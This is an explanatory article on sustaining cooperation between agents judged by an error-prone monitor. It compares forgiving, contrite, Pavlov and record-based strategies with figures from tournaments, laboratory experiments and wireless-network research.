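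The problem is worse when a monitor keeps accusing the same agents, which average error rates don't show. Suppose it wrongly flags one unusual but honest agent in half of its cooperative rounds. Cooperation is then worthwhile for that agent only if its partner forgives no more than about 12% of observed defections. If the partner forgives 30%, defecting saves the agent 1 and loses it an expected 0.80, so the agent does better by defecting. More forgiveness strengthens this incentive, so the monitor has to judge that agent more accurately.

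### Waiting for a second defection

The forgiveness probability g combines two behaviors that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) measure separately in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Leniency is waiting before punishing, for instance by continuing to cooperate after a first defection. Forgiveness, in their stricter sense, is returning to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat forgives but is not lenient, while a grim strategy that waits for three bad rounds before giving up is lenient but never forgives.

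Tit-for-two-tats withholds only after observing two defections in a row, and gives again as soon as it observes cooperation. In the running example, the monitor falsely accuses an honest agent twice in a row about once in 420 rounds, so two honest agents using this strategy would almost never start a feud in dealings of ordinary length.

Its weakness is that a partner can predict exactly when it will punish. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, so it is punished only when a correct accusation falls next to a false one, which happens 4.5% of the time in the running example. The alternating agent earns about 2.37 per round, more than the 2 it would earn from steady cooperation, while its partner earns about 0.55. A cheater can't exploit generous tit-for-tat this way, because it can't know in advance which defections will be forgiven.

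### Tournaments with noise

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments, which had no errors. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise in *When in Doubt*. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis to compare three ways of handling errors. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes, restored cooperation faster when the other players had adapted, and did so without the risk of exploitation. The third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. Wu and Axelrod judged that it was not robust.

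More recent results give weaker support for generosity. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of all 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. When every move had a 1% chance of flipping, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%.

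A tournament score depends heavily on who else enters, which may be why this result seems to contradict the 1991 one. Withholding scores well against a program that rarely retaliates, so a strategy that exploits such programs can outscore one that cooperates well with copies of itself. Axelrod's entrants also wrote their programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that many of them would probably have added error correction had they expected noise. The rerun is therefore better evidence of how a strategy performs against a mix of unfamiliar programs than of how two honest partners recover from a mistake.

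One old entry, Otto Borufsen's program, combined recovery with caution. It plays much like tit-for-tat but has routines for escaping both alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the partner seems random or very uncooperative. It won 31% of the repetitions without noise and finished tenth with noise, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues also ran tournaments that added 209 newer strategies to the original 63. The best of the original entries came 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5% noise, which suggests that some of the elaborate programs of 1980 were suited to handling noise, which their own tournament didn't include.

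### How people respond to errors

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play a repeated donation game in a Harvard laboratory. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the software reversed one in eight intended moves. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the final version of their partner's move, so they could not tell whether it was intended. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, and further sessions at a ratio of 4 used a lower error rate or no errors.

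The results below are for a ratio of 4 and cover each session's last four games, by which time players had some experience.

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 flipped | 1 move in 8 flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated after a partner's first defection (leniency) | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing (forgiveness) | 19% | 47% | 32% |

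People became more lenient and more forgiving when they knew that mistakes were possible, and many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. When errors flipped one move in sixteen, people cooperated about as much as they did without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were somewhat less lenient and forgiving at the higher error rate. This may be because more frequent errors made deliberate defection easier to hide, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

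Players also cooperated more as the gains from cooperation rose, up to a point. With one move in eight flipped, they cooperated in 32% of rounds at a ratio of 1.5, 49% at 2, and about 60% at both 2.5 and 4. This partly fits the formula for the most forgiveness that still deters defection. With the experiment's discount factor and error rates, that limit is 0.24 at a ratio of 2, 0.39 at 2.5 and 0.62 at 4. At 1.5 it is negative, so even plain tit-for-tat can't deter defection, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that the only equilibrium there is for everyone to defect. Players' measured forgiveness rose from 18% at a ratio of 2 to 33% at 2.5, but did not rise further at 4.

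At a ratio of 4, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats also earned more than any other strategy that people actually used. It was the most common cooperative strategy, used by an estimated 20% of players. Against the same mix of players, tit-for-tat would have earned only about 2% less, the grim strategy 19% less, and constant defection 29% less. Tit-for-tat does much worse against itself, but most partners here were lenient enough not to answer its retaliation.

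Even at that ratio, an estimated 23% of players always defected. Some of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it paid better.

In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise made people less cooperative when their partner followed strict tit-for-tat. They propose generosity as the way to overcome this effect.

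### Do forgiving strategies feed exploiters?

Defectors do benefit from forgiveness, to some extent. In the running example, an agent that always defects gets a gift from a tit-for-tat partner in 10% of rounds, because the monitor misses some defections, and earns 0.30 per round. Against a partner that forgives 30% of observed defections, it gets a gift in 37% of rounds and earns 1.11 per round. Bendor's *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

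Still, the exploiter would earn more by cooperating, since an agent that always gives to the same forgiving partner earns about 1.90 per round. Forgiveness below the limit of 0.59 never makes defection the better choice. In this sense, Molander could say that some generosity carries no risk of exploitation.

That argument only works on agents that respond to incentives. A broken or badly designed agent may defect regardless, and forgiving it is a pure loss. Whether forgiveness is still worthwhile depends on how common such agents are. Suppose that some of an agent's partners always defect and the rest follow the same rule as the agent. If that rule is to forgive 30% of observed defections instead of playing plain tit-for-tat, the agent gets 0.49 more per round with a partner that follows the same rule and 0.27 less with a constant defector. In the long run, the forgiving rule is better unless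 more than about 65% of partners are constant defectors. For dealings that last 20 rounds on average, the threshold is about 57%.

Subtler exploiters are harder to rule out. In the laboratory experiment, a strategy that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than the best cooperative strategy, by 0.2% at a ratio of 4 and 0.9% at 2.5. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy of this type would have gained about 5%. Fudenberg and colleagues found that players did not use these strategies, but software agents that can try thousands of variations against the same partner may be more likely to find them.

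The more serious danger is that forgiveness keeps growing until nobody punishes defection, which makes defection profitable again. If B's forgiveness is below the limit, A earns more by giving than by withholding in every round, including the round after B defects. At g = 0.3, punishing B saves A a gift worth 1 but brings an expected loss of 1.70 from B's retaliation. A therefore has no selfish reason to punish, and an agent that always cooperates does slightly better than one that sometimes retaliates. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same in their simulations, where unconditional cooperation could displace tit-for-tat at every ratio except 1.5.

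In the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), where the cost of giving was 95% of the benefit, cooperation typically collapsed because reciprocators had gradually become too lenient. But cooperation lasted nearly all the time in populations of 1,000 with strong selection and a steady supply of new strategies. Nowak attributes this to the variety of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. The simulated players' error rate could be as low as one unintended move in 10,000, so the result may not carry over to agents that rely on a monitor with a 5% false accusation rate.

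## Can an agent make amends for a defection it did not commit?

An agent can make amends for a defection it did not commit if it can see the verdict against it. It does so by continuing to give while its partner withholds one gift, and then both cooperate again. Under the running example's monitor, two honest agents that follow this rule and share every verdict cooperate in about 95% of rounds, and a cheater loses almost as much by cheating as it does under tit-for-tat. If each agent sees only its own private verdicts, the accused agent does not know it has anything to make amends for, and cooperation falls to 67%, the same as under tit-for-tat.

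### Good and bad standing

Game theorists call this rule contrite tit-for-tat. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in 1986 under the name T1. His starting point, which *Co-operation and limited rationality* quotes, is that a player in good standing is entitled to its opponent's cooperation. Both players begin in good standing, and each round updates it as follows:

- An agent that gives is in good standing.
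- An agent that withholds stays in good standing only if it was already in good standing and its partner was in bad standing.
- Any other agent that withholds is in bad standing.

An agent playing contrite tit-for-tat withholds its gift only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Suppose a full disk stops A's gift in round 1.

| Round | A | B | Standing afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
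| 1 | Tries to give but fails | Gives | A bad, B good |
| 2 | Gives | Withholds | Both good |
| 3 | Gives | Gives | Both good |

B had good reason to withhold in round 2, so B stays in good standing and A does not retaliate. Under plain tit-for-tat, A would withhold in round 3 and a feud would begin.

In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers describes the rule as a program with three states. A content agent gives. If its partner withholds without cause, it becomes provoked and withholds until the partner gives again. If it defects itself, it becomes contrite and gives until a gift goes through.

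Contrition also gives a selfish agent a reason to punish, which forgiveness takes away. A contrite partner doesn't retaliate against justified punishment, so the punisher keeps what it would have given and loses nothing.

Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that if mistakes are always possible, any sequence of moves can occur, and a strategy is stable if it is the best response to itself after every one of them. Plain tit-for-tat fails this test because, after a partner's accidental defection, it would do better to forgive than to start a cycle of retaliation. A modified tit-for-tat passes, but so does unconditional defection, so the result shows only that cooperation can last, not that it will start.

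In *The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) simulated how contrite tit-for-tat might arise. They started with populations of constant defectors and introduced new strategies at random. When the payoff for cheating a cooperator was 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it, compared with 71 when the payoff was 3.5. The simulated players made an unintended move once in a thousand times, but they never misread a move.

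The rule also needs a stored record of standing. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no log of recent moves, however long, can replace it. If two agents have been taking turns to defect, only the one that defected first is in the wrong, and a log that begins after that defection does not show which one it was.

### When the two records differ

A false accusation has a different effect from a full disk. Suppose A and B each keep their own record, and the only mistake is that B's monitor misreads A's gift in round 1.

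| Round | A | B | Standing in A's record | Standing in B's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives | Gives | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 2 | Gives | Withholds | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 3 | Withholds | Gives | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 4 | Gives | Withholds | A good, B bad | Both good |

In round 2, B punishes an offence that appears only in its own record. A's record shows B's punishment as an unprovoked defection, so A punishes B in round 3, and B's record lists that as unprovoked too. According to its own record, each agent withholds only when it has good reason to. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and their average payoff is 1 per round instead of 2. Boerlijst and colleagues found this to be the main weakness of contrite tit-for-tat, which recovers from errors in carrying out a move but not from errors in perceiving one.

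If perception errors are the only errors, private contrite tit-for-tat is the same strategy as plain tit-for-tat. An agent that follows the rule and carries out every move as intended is always in good standing in its own record, so it never has a reason to be contrite. It simply withholds after its partner appears to have withheld. Tracking standing therefore doesn't raise the cooperation rate, which remains 67%.

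Boerlijst and colleagues also tested a stricter variant called Remorse, which gives only if it was in bad standing or if both players gave in the previous round. A single misreading hurts Remorse even more, and would cut its average payoff to 0.5 per round in the running example.

Political scientists have studied the same problem between groups with conflicting histories. *Don't Look Back in Anger* argues that contrition is impossible when each side thinks it is owed an apology and has nothing to apologise for. Most formal theories of cooperation omit this case because they assume that both sides know the same history.

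### Accepting a public verdict

A shared record prevents this disagreement even when the verdict is false. A knows it sent the weather file, but it also sees that the ledger puts it in bad standing, so it can expect B to withhold once and does not retaliate. This works only if A acts on the ledger rather than its own memory. If A treats B's punishment as an offence because it remembers sending the file, the two end up taking turns retaliating again.

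To find the long-run cooperation rate, start with a round in which both agents give. The monitor accuses exactly one of them with probability 2α(1 − α). The partner then withholds until the monitor correctly reads one of the accused's gifts, which takes 1/(1 − α) rounds on average. (If the monitor accuses both, neither may punish the other, so both give.) There are therefore 2α rounds of punishment for every ordinary round, and one of the two gifts is missing in each of them:

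long-run cooperation rate = (1 + α) / (1 + 2α).

At α = 0.05 this is 1.05 / 1.10, or about 95%. The formula does not include the miss rate β because honest agents no longer need a missed defection to end a feud. A monitor that catches more defections therefore does not make them cooperate less, although it would under plain tit-for-tat.

Contrition also deters defection nearly as well as tit-for-tat. An agent that defects once saves 1 but loses an expected 2.39 in later rounds, compared with 2.42 under tit-for-tat. Random forgiveness can reach 95% cooperation too, but agents would have to overlook 46% of reported defections, and the expected loss from defecting would fall to 1.31.

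Accepting the penalty is also in the accused agent's interest. Withholding in protest would save it 1 but raise the chance of another bad verdict from 5% to 90%, an expected loss of about 2.47. An innocent agent has the same reason to give as a guilty one, because both need a good verdict in the next round.

The arrangement isn't fair, though. With each false accusation, the accused loses a gift worth 3 and its partner saves 1. B's own files may show that the weather readings arrived, but B gains by withholding its gift, so it has no selfish reason to correct the ledger.

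The unfairness is greatest for an agent that the monitor keeps accusing. Suppose the monitor flags an unusual but honest agent in half of its cooperative rounds and never wrongly accuses its partner. The unusual agent gives in every round but receives a gift in only half, so it earns 0.5 per round while its partner earns 2.5. It still does slightly better by giving than by withholding, because withholding once saves it 1 but loses it an expected 1.14.

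### Wireless networks that share what they observe

Engineers encountered this problem in ad hoc wireless networks, where devices pass along each other's data without a central station. Forwarding uses battery power, so a selfish device might send its own packets but drop those from other devices.

*Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) proposed a monitor called a watchdog. When device A hands a packet to B to pass on to C, A's watchdog keeps a copy and listens for B's transmission. If it does not hear the packet in time, it adds one to B's failure count, and reports B to the sender if the count passes a threshold.

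The watchdog can go wrong when two radio signals collide at A. B may have forwarded the packet while another device's transmission kept A from hearing it. A cannot distinguish this from a dropped packet, so Marti and colleagues recommend that it watch B for longer before accusing it.

In simulations of 50 devices over 200 seconds, with no devices misbehaving, the watchdogs still made an average of 111 false accusations when the devices moved constantly and 39 when they paused for a minute between moves.

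These accusations barely reduced the amount of data that got through. Marti and colleagues suggest that many of the accused devices were moving out of range or sat in areas with many collisions, so avoiding them may even have helped. The penalty was also mild, because a second program, the pathrater, steered traffic away from accused devices but still let them send their own packets. A falsely accused device therefore relayed less traffic for others and had no reason to retaliate.

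Devices that punish a neighbour by dropping its packets risk retaliation. A collision can make an honest device look selfish. If a neighbour then drops that device's packets in response, the honest device sees an unprovoked defection.

DARWIN, which Juan José Jaramillo and R. Srikant proposed in 2007, adapts contrite tit-for-tat to this situation. Neighbours tell each other what share of packets each appears to have dropped, so a device learns how selfish it looks. It uses these figures to work out its own standing and its neighbour's, without counting justified retaliation as an offence. It then drops the neighbour's packets only to the extent that the neighbour's standing is worse. A device that looks selfish because of collisions therefore keeps forwarding while its neighbour punishes it. Jaramillo and Srikant proved that DARWIN can achieve full cooperation even with imperfect measurements.

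DARWIN turns two private records into a shared one, but only if neighbours report honestly. A device that exaggerates how many of its packets a neighbour dropped could drop more of that neighbour's packets without being punished. Buchegger and Le Boudec, in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, designed a system for networks where some reports are false. Each device keeps a reputation rating and a trust rating for every other device that matters to it. They also considered having devices rely only on their own observations, but this wastes the information that others could provide.

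### Recovering without agreeing who was at fault

Some strategies recover from a misreading without a shared record. The best known is Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift because it changes its move only after a low payoff. It gives if both agents made the same move in the previous round and withholds otherwise. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

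Boerlijst and colleagues proposed a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which resumes giving only after two consecutive rounds in which both agents withheld. The table shows how each version recovers after B misreads A's gift in round 1.

| Round | Pavlov: A | Pavlov: B | Prudent Pavlov: A | Prudent Pavlov: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| 2 | Gives | Withholds | Gives | Withholds |
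| 3 | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| 4 | Gives | Gives | Withholds | Withholds |
| 5 | Gives | Gives | Gives | Gives |

Neither agent needs to know who was at fault, because once both have withheld cooperation in the same round, their moves match again, whatever caused the conflict. Prudent Pavlov labels its own defections to count the rounds, but it keeps no record of its partner's standing, so the agents cannot disagree about who is in good standing.

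One misreading leads to three withheld gifts under Pavlov and five under Prudent Pavlov before cooperation recovers, compared with one under contrition with a public verdict.

Pavlov is also easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, it withholds in one round and, because both withheld, gives in the next, so the defector gets a gift every other round. Prudent Pavlov gives such a partner a gift only every third round. Both versions also exploit a partner that always cooperates. After defecting once by accident, they keep defecting because the partner never retaliates.

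Whether Pavlov can hold its own against rival strategies depends on the payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues show that, if errors are rare, it is stable when

T + δP < R + δR,

where T, R and P are again the payoffs for cheating, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The left side is what an agent gets by defecting once and then sitting through a round of mutual defection. The right side is what it gets from two rounds of cooperation. In the running example, this is 3 against 3.9, so Pavlov is stable. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section's table, it is 5.95 against 5.85, so Pavlov just fails. Prudent Pavlov adds a second round of punishment and passes in both games.

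The next table compares the strategies under the running example's monitor, with independent errors and no implementation errors. All the rates are long-run averages.

| Strategy | Cooperation between honest partners | What a constant defector earns per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 67% | 0.30 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, private verdicts | 67% | 0.30 |
| Prudent Pavlov, private verdicts | 74% | 0.96 |
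| Pavlov, private verdicts | 85% | 1.50 |
| Forgiving 30% of defections | 91% | 1.11 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, public verdicts | 95% | 0.32 |

Prudent Pavlov does poorly here because new mistakes often interrupt its long recovery, so it is better suited to a monitor that rarely errs. Plain Pavlov cooperates more but hardly deters constant defection, which earns 1.50 per round while cooperating earns 1.70. This fits Wu and Axelrod's judgment that Pavlov is not robust. For two agents with private monitors, random forgiveness is the best of the three. It produces more cooperation than either version of Pavlov and lets a defector earn less than plain Pavlov does.

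*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes another strategy that does not rely on public standing. The strategy combines tit-for-tat with its opposite, which withholds after a gift and gives after a defection. This combination keeps cooperation stable despite implementation errors. A false accusation is a perception error, so the result does not directly apply.

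### What an apology should cost

Under contrite tit-for-tat, an agent apologises by giving while it receives nothing. This is slow, and the partner may not recognise it as an apology. The agent could instead make an explicit payment and keep cooperating.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models this in a population of 100 agents playing a repeated donation game. Giving costs 1 and brings the partner 2, and a game lasts ten rounds on average. Before the game begins, either agent can pay 0.25 to propose that both cooperate in every round. An agent that breaks the agreement owes its partner 4, and the agreement ends. Agents sometimes make moves they did not intend, so honest agents break agreements too.

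In games without apologies, the most successful agents proposed agreements, kept them, and took revenge when an agreement failed, usually by defecting for the rest of the game. This produced more cooperation than in games without agreements, but one mistake could still end a profitable partnership.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let an agent that had defected pay its partner to keep the agreement going. The outcome depended on the price:

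- **Below 1, the cost of giving:** Dishonest agents took over. They accepted agreements, defected in every round and apologised each time, because apologising was cheaper than cooperating. There was less cooperation than with revenge alone.
- **Between 1 and 4:** Agents that cooperated, apologised for their mistakes and forgave those who did the same were at their most successful. Cooperation rose well above the level that revenge had produced.
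- **Above about 7, with one move in ten going wrong:** Apologising cost honest agents too much, and revenge became the better strategy again.

When agents could set their own terms, those that demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more likely to forgive a costlier apology. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* adds that an apology can work without being costly if nobody can fake it. A language model can write a remorseful message with almost no compute, so payment is the more practical option for AI agents.

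In this model, an agent that apologises really has defected, if only by mistake. With a fallible monitor, agents must pay whenever they are accused, even falsely, which raises the minimum fee needed to deter defection. Suppose that in the running example each accused agent pays its partner a fee F. An agent that gives loses 1 plus an expected fee of 0.05F, while an agent that withholds pays an expected fee of 0.90F. An agent does better by giving only if F is more than 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

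The maximum is much higher in a long partnership. Future cooperation is worth 2 per round, or 38 in total after discounting, so an agent would pay up to 38 to keep its partner from leaving for good. This assumes both agents are accused equally often, so the fees they pay and receive cancel out on average.

The range of workable fees is far narrower for the unusual agent that the monitor flags in half of its cooperative rounds. This agent does better to defect and pay if the fee is below 2.50, and to leave the partnership if the fee is above about 4. A fee of 2 would therefore keep ordinary agents cooperating, but this agent would still do better to defect.

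A fee has one clear advantage over a withheld gift. When B withholds a gift, A loses 3 and B saves only 1, so the pair is worse off by 2. When A pays B a fee, the pair loses nothing, and both can go on giving in the same round.

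## Can repeated observation separate accidents from intent?

Repeated observation can separate an honest agent from one that defects often, as long as the monitor's errors are independent. An agent that defects occasionally is much harder to catch. If the monitor misreads the same legitimate behaviour every time, further observation only produces more false accusations.

Suppose B thinks there is a 95% chance that A gave in a particular round. The monitor in the running example makes an accusation after 90% of defections and 5% of gifts, so one accusation lowers that chance to 51%. B can learn nothing more about that round from the same monitor, but later rounds show what kind of partner A is. B can then forgive more or less depending on A's record, unlike an agent with a fixed forgiveness g.

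### Counting accusations

The simplest method is to count accusations across several rounds. Over 20 rounds, the monitor accuses 64% of honest agents at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only 1.6% four or more times.

The next table compares honest agents with a cheat that defects in 15% of rounds. The monitor accuses the cheat in about 18% of rounds, correctly in 13.5% and falsely in 4.25%.

| Accusations in 20 rounds that bring punishment | Honest agents punished | Cheats that escape |
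| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 73% |

No row does well in both columns, but a longer window can. If B waits 100 rounds and punishes after 11 accusations, it punishes 1.1% of honest agents and misses 2.3% of cheats. However, with a discount factor of 0.95, fewer than 1% of interactions last 100 rounds.

Judging a record instead of a single act goes back at least to Rubinstein's *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (1979), which considers taxpayers who leave out income and say they forgot. Under its rule, the authorities punish an offence only if the person's past offence rate exceeds the accident rate by more than a margin, which shrinks as the record grows. With an accident rate of 5%, the smallest margin that works allows offences in about 12% of the first 20 rounds, 9% of the first 100 and 6.4% of the first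 1,000. The authorities then almost surely punish an honest person only a finite number of times, however long the game lasts. With no margin, they would keep punishing honest people forever. With a fixed margin, people could deliberately offend at a rate equal to half the margin and almost never be punished for it.

### Periodic reviews

*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) extends Rubinstein's approach to players who discount the future. In its model, an employer can see whether each period ends in success or failure, but not how hard the worker tries. The employer pays the agreed wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the count is more than B below the total that honest effort would produce on average, both sides stop cooperating for M periods, and then a new review begins.

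Luck changes the total by an amount that grows with the square root of R. The margin grows faster than that, so an honest worker nearly always passes a long review. But it grows more slowly than R, so longer reviews leave proportionally less room for shirking. Radner proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full efficiency this way.

The rule of four accusations in 20 rounds is a review of this kind. An honest agent can expect 19 clean verdicts and needs 17 to pass, a margin of 2. In the running example, this review is too slow to deter cheating. Defecting in round 1 saves the agent 1 and raises its chance of failing by about 4.5 percentage points. Even if failure ended cooperation for good, the agent would lose at most 2 per round from round 21 onwards, so the expected loss, discounted back to round 1, is only about 0.65. With a discount factor of 0.99, the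 expected loss would be about 7, which is more than enough to deter the defection.

An agent that sees its verdicts as they arrive can also work out when defection is safe. About 42% of honest agents have a clean record after 17 rounds, and any of them could defect in the last three rounds and still pass. An agent with four early accusations has already failed, so it has no reason to cooperate for the rest of the window. Radner recognised both problems. He suggested rewarding performance above the quota and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls.

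Hiding the verdicts until the review would make this kind of timing harder. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, prove that the gain is small when agents are patient. Pooling many rounds makes the evidence more precise, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects almost cancel.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) uses the order of a partner's moves as well as their number. Its program, the Derived Belief Strategy, starts with tit-for-tat as its model of the partner. It sorts rounds into four situations according to what both players did in the previous round. If the partner keeps responding to a situation in the same way, the program treats that response as a firm rule.

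When the partner's move breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule but starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program treats the change as real and starts to learn the partner's new behaviour. Au and Nau call this symbolic noise detection.

The threshold for inferring intent has to be fairly high because accidents sometimes happen in a row by chance. If 10% of moves go wrong, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing two accidents in a row and a 16% chance of containing three in a row.

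Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in the noisy category of a 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition, in which 165 programs played 200-round games and noise flipped 10% of moves. Seven versions finished in the top ten, and the best came third. The top two programs each had a team of helper programs that sacrificed their own scores to raise their leader's.

| Program | Rank | Average score | Both cooperated | Program cooperated, partner defected |
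| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derived Belief Strategy (best version) | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

The last two columns cover games against the 105 programs that were not part of such teams. The Derived Belief Strategy reached mutual cooperation about as often as tit-for-two-tats and fell victim to defection less often. It scored about 5% higher than either simple strategy.

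The method works best on partners with clear habits, which most of the competition's programs had. Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" could exploit it by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting without provocation. Each defection looks like an accident, and the next cooperative move under the same conditions resets the count of violations. A tally that never reset would at least accumulate evidence against such a partner. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006), a longer account of the program, says that a proper statistical test would be better than counting violations.

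### Inferring what the partner meant

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that uses probability theory to infer its partner's intentions. The game has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player's intended move flips with probability ε. Both players see the resulting moves, so all errors are implementation errors, but neither player sees the other's intentions.

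The agent knows ε. It learns from experience how its partner responds, including p, the chance that a partner still means to cooperate after a round in which both did. If it then observes a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

This is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With 5% noise, an agent that looks at one round at a time forgives a defection only if it was already more than 95% sure that its partner was cooperative.

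To judge several rounds together, Mahadew and Shock compare two explanations for k defections in h rounds. One is that the partner meant to cooperate in all of them, which has a prior probability of p^h. The other is that the partner was hostile and meant to defect in all of them, and it gets the remaining probability, 1 − p^h. The largest number of defections that the agent puts down to noise is

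k* = ½ × [h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε) / ε)], rounded down.

The first term, h/2, is the point at which the observed moves support both explanations equally. The second term adjusts this point for the agent's prior trust in its partner, relative to how informative one observation is. Noisier moves are less informative, so prior trust counts for more when noise is high.

With h = 3, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the prior odds of good intentions are 0.857 to 0.143, or about 6 to 1, and each observed move shifts the odds by a factor of 19. The formula gives ½ × (3 + 1.79/2.94) = 1.80, which rounds down to 1. The odds are about 114 to 1 in the partner's favour after one defection and two cooperative moves, but about 3 to 1 against after two defections and one cooperative move.

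The figure of 114 to 1 is misleadingly high because the formula compares constant goodwill only with constant hostility, and a partner might instead have defected deliberately just once. When that possibility is included, the chance that the partner meant well in all three rounds is just under 50%, and the agent would not forgive even one defection. Mahadew and Shock report that including partly hostile windows lowers the threshold by at most one defection, but in this example one defection is all the agent would otherwise have forgiven. Like Au and Nau's program, the formula works well for distinguishing accidents from a complete change of behaviour but poorly for distinguishing them from occasional cheating.

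### Results against three kinds of partner

Mahadew and Shock compared their agent with one that learned in a similar way but took every move at face value. They ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds at each noise level from 0% to 25%.

Inferring intentions helped against tit-for-tat at most noise levels, but the two agents performed alike at 25% noise. The advantage seems small. In the shorter games that Mahadew and Shock used to choose settings, the selected versions' average scores differed by at most 0.01 per round at noise levels up to 15%.

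The inferring agent also needed a built-in incentive to explore. With the incentive and 10% noise, the agent and tit-for-tat both cooperated in 70% of rounds. Without the incentive, they did so in at most 20%, because the agent rarely cooperated for long enough to learn that tit-for-tat would cooperate in return.

Cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) collapsed at any noise level above zero. Both learning agents found that constant defection against Pavlov earned them 5 and 1 alternately, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The inferring agent scored slightly less because it gave its partner more benefit of the doubt and so took longer to start exploiting Pavlov.

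The third partner was a copy of the agent. In the table, p is the value the agents had learned by round 500, and h is 5. The last column shows what the rate would be if both agents always meant to cooperate and only noise interfered.

| Noise | Learned p | Chance of five rounds of goodwill, p⁵ | Defections forgiven in five rounds | Mutual cooperation | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
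| 5% | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 25% | 72% |

When noise rises from 10% to 15%, cooperation falls by more than half, although the agents still forgive two defections in five rounds. Their ability to recognise accidents hardly changes. Even at 15% noise, a well-meaning partner shows two or fewer defections in 97% of five-round windows, while a hostile partner does so in only 3%.

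The agents stop cooperating because their partners really do become hostile. An unlucky run of flipped moves convinces A that B is defecting on purpose, so A starts defecting on purpose too. B correctly infers that A's defections are deliberate and retaliates. Both agents learn from these rounds, which lowers p and makes the next accident harder to forgive. At 15% noise, p⁵ is well below one half, so each agent expects at least one deliberate defection in the next five rounds. Tit-for-tat doesn't start this spiral because its rule never changes, and it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does.

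An agent that takes moves at face value became gradually less cooperative with a copy of itself as noise increased, with no such tipping point. At 15% noise, it scored higher than the inferring agent.

Agents that began by expecting reciprocity avoided the collapse, cooperating in 71% of rounds at 15% noise, almost the highest rate possible. In the same comparison, agents that began with no expectations cooperated in 26% of rounds, and those that began by expecting defection cooperated in 14%.

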